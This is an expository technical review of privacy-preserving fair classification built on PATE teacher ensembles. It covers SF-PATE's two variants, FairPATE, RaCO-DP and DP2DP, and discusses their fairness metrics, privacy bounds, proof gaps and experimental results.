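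Another option is to skip contested records. Confident-GNMax, a scheme from Papernot and colleagues, adds noise to the winning label's vote count and labels the record only if the result passes a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. Interactive-GNMax also uses the student's current predictions to avoid privacy loss on labels the student already gets right. The argument for skipping contested records is that their labels cause the most privacy loss and are the most likely to be wrong. In some experiments, Papernot and colleagues found that, for the same number of labels, students trained on these selected noisy labels almost always did better than students trained on noise-free ones.

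Tran and Fioretto warn that the sampling bias from skipping records could itself create unfairness. In the earlier example, the two groups' votes typically split 135–15 and 90–60. If the threshold is 105 votes and the noise added in the check has a standard deviation of 50, about 73% of the first group's records pass, compared with 38% of the second's. A public sample with equal numbers from each group would then produce a training set that is about 66% from the first group. Soft labels avoid this bias by keeping every record.

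*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) filters records differently. PAC privacy limits how well an attacker can infer the private data, and the method releases a noisy vector that encodes the predicted class. A statistical test then discards labels that the noise could easily have changed, which keeps the chance of accepting an altered label below a chosen limit. The test uses only the released vector and the publicly known noise distribution, so it causes no further privacy loss. It could still discard more records from one group than from another.

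## SF-PATE: building group fairness into the ensemble

Soft labels can reduce the harm that noise does to each group, but they don't correct unfairness that the student learns from its teachers. If the teachers approve fewer loans for women, a student that copies them exactly will too, even though its excess-risk gap is zero. *SF-PATE* (Scalable, Fair, and Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), by Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), addresses this by training either the student or the teachers to treat groups more equally.

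To correct a difference between groups during training, an algorithm needs data on who belongs to which group. Tran and colleagues point out that US law keeps racial identifiers out of consumer-lending models. With SF-PATE, the owner trains on people's group attributes and adds noise so that the released student model reveals little about those attributes. This reduces the risk of disclosure, but it doesn't help an owner who isn't allowed to collect or use the attribute.

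### Fairness violation and attribute privacy

Tran and colleagues measure unfairness with a criterion h, a number calculated for each record from the prediction and the true label. The fairness violation is the largest difference between a group's average on h and the population's:

violation = max over groups a of |E[h | group a] − E[h]|.

A model is α-fair if its violation is at most α. For demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, h is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 otherwise. For accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates, h is 1 for a wrong prediction. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, so it needs two criteria.

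The preprint's formula for equalized odds doesn't quite match that definition. It uses the share of each whole group that is both truly positive and predicted positive, when it should use the share of truly positive members who are predicted positive. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50% of one and 20% of the other are truly positive. A perfect classifier has a true-positive rate of 100% in both, but the formula gives 50% and 20%. Both are 15 points from the population's 35%, which counts as a violation.

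SF-PATE's privacy guarantee is narrower than ordinary PATE's. It compares datasets that differ only in one person's group attribute, and it treats everyone's other features as public. An ε of 1 limits what the student reveals about a loan applicant's gender, but not about their income. The formula for ε is the same as in ordinary PATE, but the values aren't comparable because ordinary PATE's ε covers the whole record. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, object to protecting only the sensitive attribute. Someone could still identify a person from the other features, and could infer the attribute if it correlates with them.

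### Teachers that vote on a person's group

In SF_S-PATE (S for "student"), each teacher learns from its own slice of the data to predict a person's group, instead of the final label, from the other features. The teachers are ordinary classifiers with no privacy or fairness built in. They vote on the group of each of the student's records, and the student trains using the group that wins the noisy vote.

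The student then learns from the true labels while keeping its fairness violation, calculated with the noisy groups, below α:

minimise Σ ℓ(student's prediction on x, true label of x) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖², subject to violation ≤ α.

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters of a model trained only for accuracy. A larger λ keeps the student closer to that model, which leaves less room for fairness. Training θ₀ doesn't use the group attribute, so it reveals nothing that the privacy guarantee protects.

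To enforce the constraint, Tran and colleagues use the Lagrangian dual method, which Fioretto and other co-authors had adapted to neural networks in 2020. It turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight μ:

loss + μ · (violation − α).

Training alternates between changing the model's parameters to lower this total and raising μ if the violation is still above α. The penalty keeps growing while the model breaks the constraint, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. A count of positive predictions has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the model's scores instead. The experiments set α to 0, the strictest value.

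### Teachers that are fair themselves

SF_T-PATE (T for "teachers") applies the fairness constraint when training the teachers. Each teacher learns to predict the final label, and uses the true group attributes in its slice of the data to keep its own fairness violation below α. The teachers vote on labels as in ordinary PATE, and the student learns from the labels that win the noisy vote, without any constraint. Changing one person's group still affects only one teacher, so the privacy loss is the same as in SF_S-PATE.

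The student's objective again includes the term λ‖θ − θ₀‖². If λ = 0, the student never uses a true label, and the guarantee covers labels as well as groups. Any larger λ removes that extra protection, because θ₀ comes from a model trained on true labels. In the preprint's experiments λ was 0.001, so the labels had no formal protection. The same term pulls the student towards a model trained without regard to fairness, though the pull is probably weak at this value. (The preprint's introduction and conclusion credit SF_S-PATE with protecting labels. That must be a slip, since its student trains on the true ones.)

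### How much the guarantees promise

SF_S-PATE's student meets its constraint for the noisy groups, and Theorem 1 limits how badly it can violate it for the true ones. Take a particular record and group, and compare the probability that a person with that record belongs to the group with the probability that the noisy vote puts them there. Let η be the largest such difference over all records and groups. If h lies between 0 and B, Tran and colleagues prove in the IJCAI version that

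violation for true groups ≤ α + 2ηB / min(p_a · p̃_a),

where p_a is group a's true share of the population, p̃_a is its share according to the vote, and the minimum is over all groups. They also show that p_a − η can replace p̃_a if every group's share is larger than η. If the smallest group is 20% of the population, η = 0.01 and B = 1, the vote could add up to 0.53 to the violation. A limit of 53 percentage points rules out very little.

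The preprint gave a much tighter bound, ηB/(p_a − η), which is about 0.05 in the same example. The vote can change a group's overall share as well as the probabilities for individual records, and the preprint's proof omitted the change in share. A different argument shows that the bound still holds. It compares the distribution of records that truly belong to group a with the distribution of records that the vote assigns to it. Errors on individual records contribute at most η/p̃_a to the total difference between the two, and the change in the group's share contributes at most another η/p̃_a. The average of h can change by at most B times half that total, or ηB/p̃_a.

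A more serious problem is that η may be large. Suppose 70% of people with a certain record are women. If every teacher learns this, they all vote "woman", and the vote assigns nearly everyone with that record to that group. Then η is about 0.3, which is more than the smallest group's 20% share, so the simpler form of the bound no longer applies. Tran and colleagues describe a small η as a sign that the teachers agree, but agreement makes η small only if the features nearly determine a person's group, in which case anyone who has the features can also guess the group well.

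Theorem 2 bounds the fairness violation of the noisy vote in SF_T-PATE. It compares the joint distribution of all the teachers' votes and the true label in each group with that in the population. If no event's probability differs by more than η, the violation is at most ηB. The vote is therefore perfectly fair if votes and true labels are jointly independent of group, which requires every group to have the same base rate (share of positive cases). If two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, η is at least 0.15 however fair the teachers are. For demographic parity, one could drop the true labels from the comparison, since h doesn't use them.

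The theorem also does not use the constraint that the teachers satisfy. Suppose that each of 300 teachers approves 60% of both groups. In one group, the teachers all approve the same people, so the ensemble approves 60%. In the other, they choose independently, so each applicant gets about 180 of the 300 votes and, without noise, the ensemble approves almost everyone. The ensemble therefore violates demographic parity even though every teacher satisfies it. The theorem also does not cover the student, which must generalise from a few hundred of these votes.

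### What the experiments found

Tran and colleagues tested both variants on the same five datasets that Tran and Fioretto used, but changed the UTKFace task to predicting race. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds and compared the results with two earlier methods. PF-LD, which Tran, Fioretto and Pascal Van Hentenryck published in 2021, combines DP-SGD with the Lagrangian dual method and adds noise to the updates of both the model and the penalty's weight. M, which Hussein Mozannar and co-authors published in 2020, randomly changes some people's recorded groups and then trains an ordinary fair classifier.

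On the tabular data, both variants violated demographic parity less than the two baselines and were usually more accurate. SF_T-PATE outperformed both baselines on every tabular dataset. The SF-PATE models' average accuracy was within 2% of that of their non-private counterparts, and they reduced violations by a factor of up to about ten.

Much of M's disadvantage comes from how it adds noise. At ε = 1, it keeps a person's true group 73% of the time when there are two groups, but only 25% of the time with UTKFace's nine age bands. For SF_S-PATE with 200 student records and δ = 0.0001, the same ε requires σ of about 88, and noise that size overturns a unanimous vote of 300 teachers less than 1% of the time. But Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, note that M's privacy is local, so it can protect people even from whoever collects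 the data. SF-PATE's owner, by contrast, has to see everyone's true group.

On the Income data, the teachers' votes also recovered people's true groups more accurately than M did, and larger ensembles were more accurate. But accuracy is a weak test when one group is much larger than the other. If 85% of people are white, teachers who always vote "white" are 85% accurate but never identify a non-white person, so the student would have no second group to compare.

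SF-PATE can use any existing fair-training method without a new privacy proof. To demonstrate this, Tran and colleagues introduced generalized demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group. Any cut-off a lender later chooses would then approve the same share of each group. PF-LD had no privacy analysis for the constraints they used, so they compared SF-PATE only with M, on the Income data. SF-PATE was more accurate, and the differences between the groups' scores were often much smaller.

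But their constraints are weaker than the definition because they match only the average score and the average squared score. Suppose that half of one group scores 0.3 and half scores 0.7, while 84% of another scores 0.5, 8% scores 0 and 8% scores 1. Both averages match, but 50% of the first group and 8% of the second would pass an approval cut-off of 0.6.

For UTKFace, the student was a ResNet-50, an image network with over 23 million parameters. PF-LD couldn't complete one pass through the data in an hour. Both SF-PATE variants were much more accurate than M, with similar or lower violations of accuracy parity. The table gives the seconds each method took to produce a model with ε = 1, using 300 teachers for SF-PATE.

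| Dataset | SF_S-PATE | SF_T-PATE | M | PF-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 14 | 13 | 31 | 116 |
| Parkinsons | 8 | 8 | 17 | 31 |
| Income | 55 | 56 | 129 | 1,234 |
| Credit card | 30 | 31 | 76 | 575 |
| UTKFace | 1,669 | 1,662 | 3,248 | Not available |

Tran and colleagues say SF_S-PATE is up to three times as fast as M and up to 100 times as fast as PF-LD, but the largest speed ratios in the table are about 2.5 and 22.

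They don't say whether these times include training the teachers, or whether the teachers trained in parallel. The tabular experiments ran on one desktop computer. Training 300 teachers one after another on it need not be slow, because together they process only as many records per pass as one model trained on all the data. The UTKFace experiments ran on a cluster of 300 GPUs, enough for one per teacher if the ensemble had the 300 teachers listed in the table, so parallel training may explain much of the speed. The UTKFace teachers were also small convolutional networks, and only the student was a ResNet-50.

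### Small slices and undisclosed groups

With 300 teachers, the preprint's figures imply that each slice holds only about 26 bank customers or 14 Parkinsons records, or about 47 photographs to cover nine age bands. If 10% of the bank's customers were over 60, an average slice would hold two or three of them, and about one slice in 15 would have none. A fairness constraint means little with so few people. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that SF_T-PATE needs enough members of every group in each slice, and point out that SF_S-PATE avoids the problem by training only one fair model. But SF_S-PATE's teachers still have to learn to recognise members of the small group from the same few examples. Both variants require the owner to store every teacher.

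SF_S-PATE raises a further privacy problem because it assigns a group to people who may not have disclosed one. As in ordinary PATE, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the people being labelled, so an accurate guess can reveal their group. Better teachers make the student's constraint more reliable but also make these guesses more accurate. The owner could limit the exposure by deleting the noisy group labels after training.

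### Refusing to answer when parity would suffer

Yaghini and colleagues took a different approach with FairPATE, which builds on the version of PATE that skips records when too few teachers agree. Its privacy guarantee covers whole records. After the noisy vote selects a label, FairPATE checks demographic parity across the records labeled so far. It refuses to label the new record if doing so would make the rate of that label in the record's group exceed the rate among everyone else by γ or more. It starts these checks only after labeling a minimum number of records from the group, to avoid judging from too few cases.

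Suppose γ is 5 points, and FairPATE has approved 60 of 100 people in one group and 55 of 100 in the other. Approving one more person from the first group would raise its rate to 60.4%, which is 5.4 points above the other group's, so FairPATE does not answer the query. This check causes no extra privacy loss because it uses only labels that are already private and group attributes that come with the queries. However, whether someone gets an answer can depend on earlier queries.

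FairPATE's student applies the same rule when it makes predictions so, unlike SF-PATE's student, it needs each person's group at that stage too. On UTKFace, where the task was to predict gender and the groups were defined by race, FairPATE reduced the disparity to 1 point with 83.8% accuracy at ε = 8.65, but answered only 78% of queries. At ε = 2 it answered 98%, with a disparity of 13 points and 74.0% accuracy. Another method or a person would have to decide the cases it refused.

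Yaghini and colleagues did not test SF-PATE, but they argue against enforcing fairness in the teachers, the approach SF_T-PATE takes. They prove that removing private records to balance a dataset can increase ε, tripling it when γ is 5 points, and conclude that fair teachers leak more private information. Their proof applies to a balancing step that uses the whole dataset. In SF_T-PATE, each teacher enforces fairness on its own slice, so one person's data still changes at most one vote and ε doesn't rise.

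They also tested a design closer to SF_S-PATE, in which PATE supplies the labels and the student trains with a fairness penalty, using known groups. With the same refusal rule at prediction time and the same 1-point disparity on UTKFace, this design had 81.4% accuracy and answered 74% of queries, at a slightly higher ε of 10. The result favours FairPATE, but the tested design lacks SF_S-PATE's main feature, the noisy vote on groups.

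### Later methods without teachers

Newer work has weakened one argument for SF-PATE, which is that other methods need a separate privacy analysis for each new fairness criterion. RaCO-DP, a 2025 method from Yaghini and colleagues, protects whole records and handles any criterion that depends on groups' prediction rates, including demographic parity and equalized odds. At each training step, it adds up the model's predictions by group and class and adds noise to the totals. It uses these noisy totals to calculate the fairness penalty and adjust the penalty's weight, so one privacy analysis covers all such criteria. On photographs of celebrities, a network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy with a 10-point disparity at ε = 1, compared with 95% accuracy for the non-private model.

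*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) introduces DP2DP, which corrects a private classifier after training. It uses unlabelled records to learn a private adjustment to each class's score, which favours one group over the other until their prediction rates are close. With N unlabelled records, the expected fairness violation exceeds its target by at most a constant times log(N)/√N. On the Income data, at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, DP2DP made fewer errors than PF-LD and another baseline at similar or lower disparity. Like FairPATE, it needs each person's group at prediction time.

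The evaluations of RaCO-DP and DP2DP don't include SF-PATE, and SF-PATE's earlier wins over PF-LD don't show how it would rank against either method. Yaghini and colleagues consider methods that protect only the sensitive attribute not directly comparable with theirs. FairPATE has also been hard to compare with other methods, and *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) leaves it out of the baselines partly for lack of a reproducible implementation.
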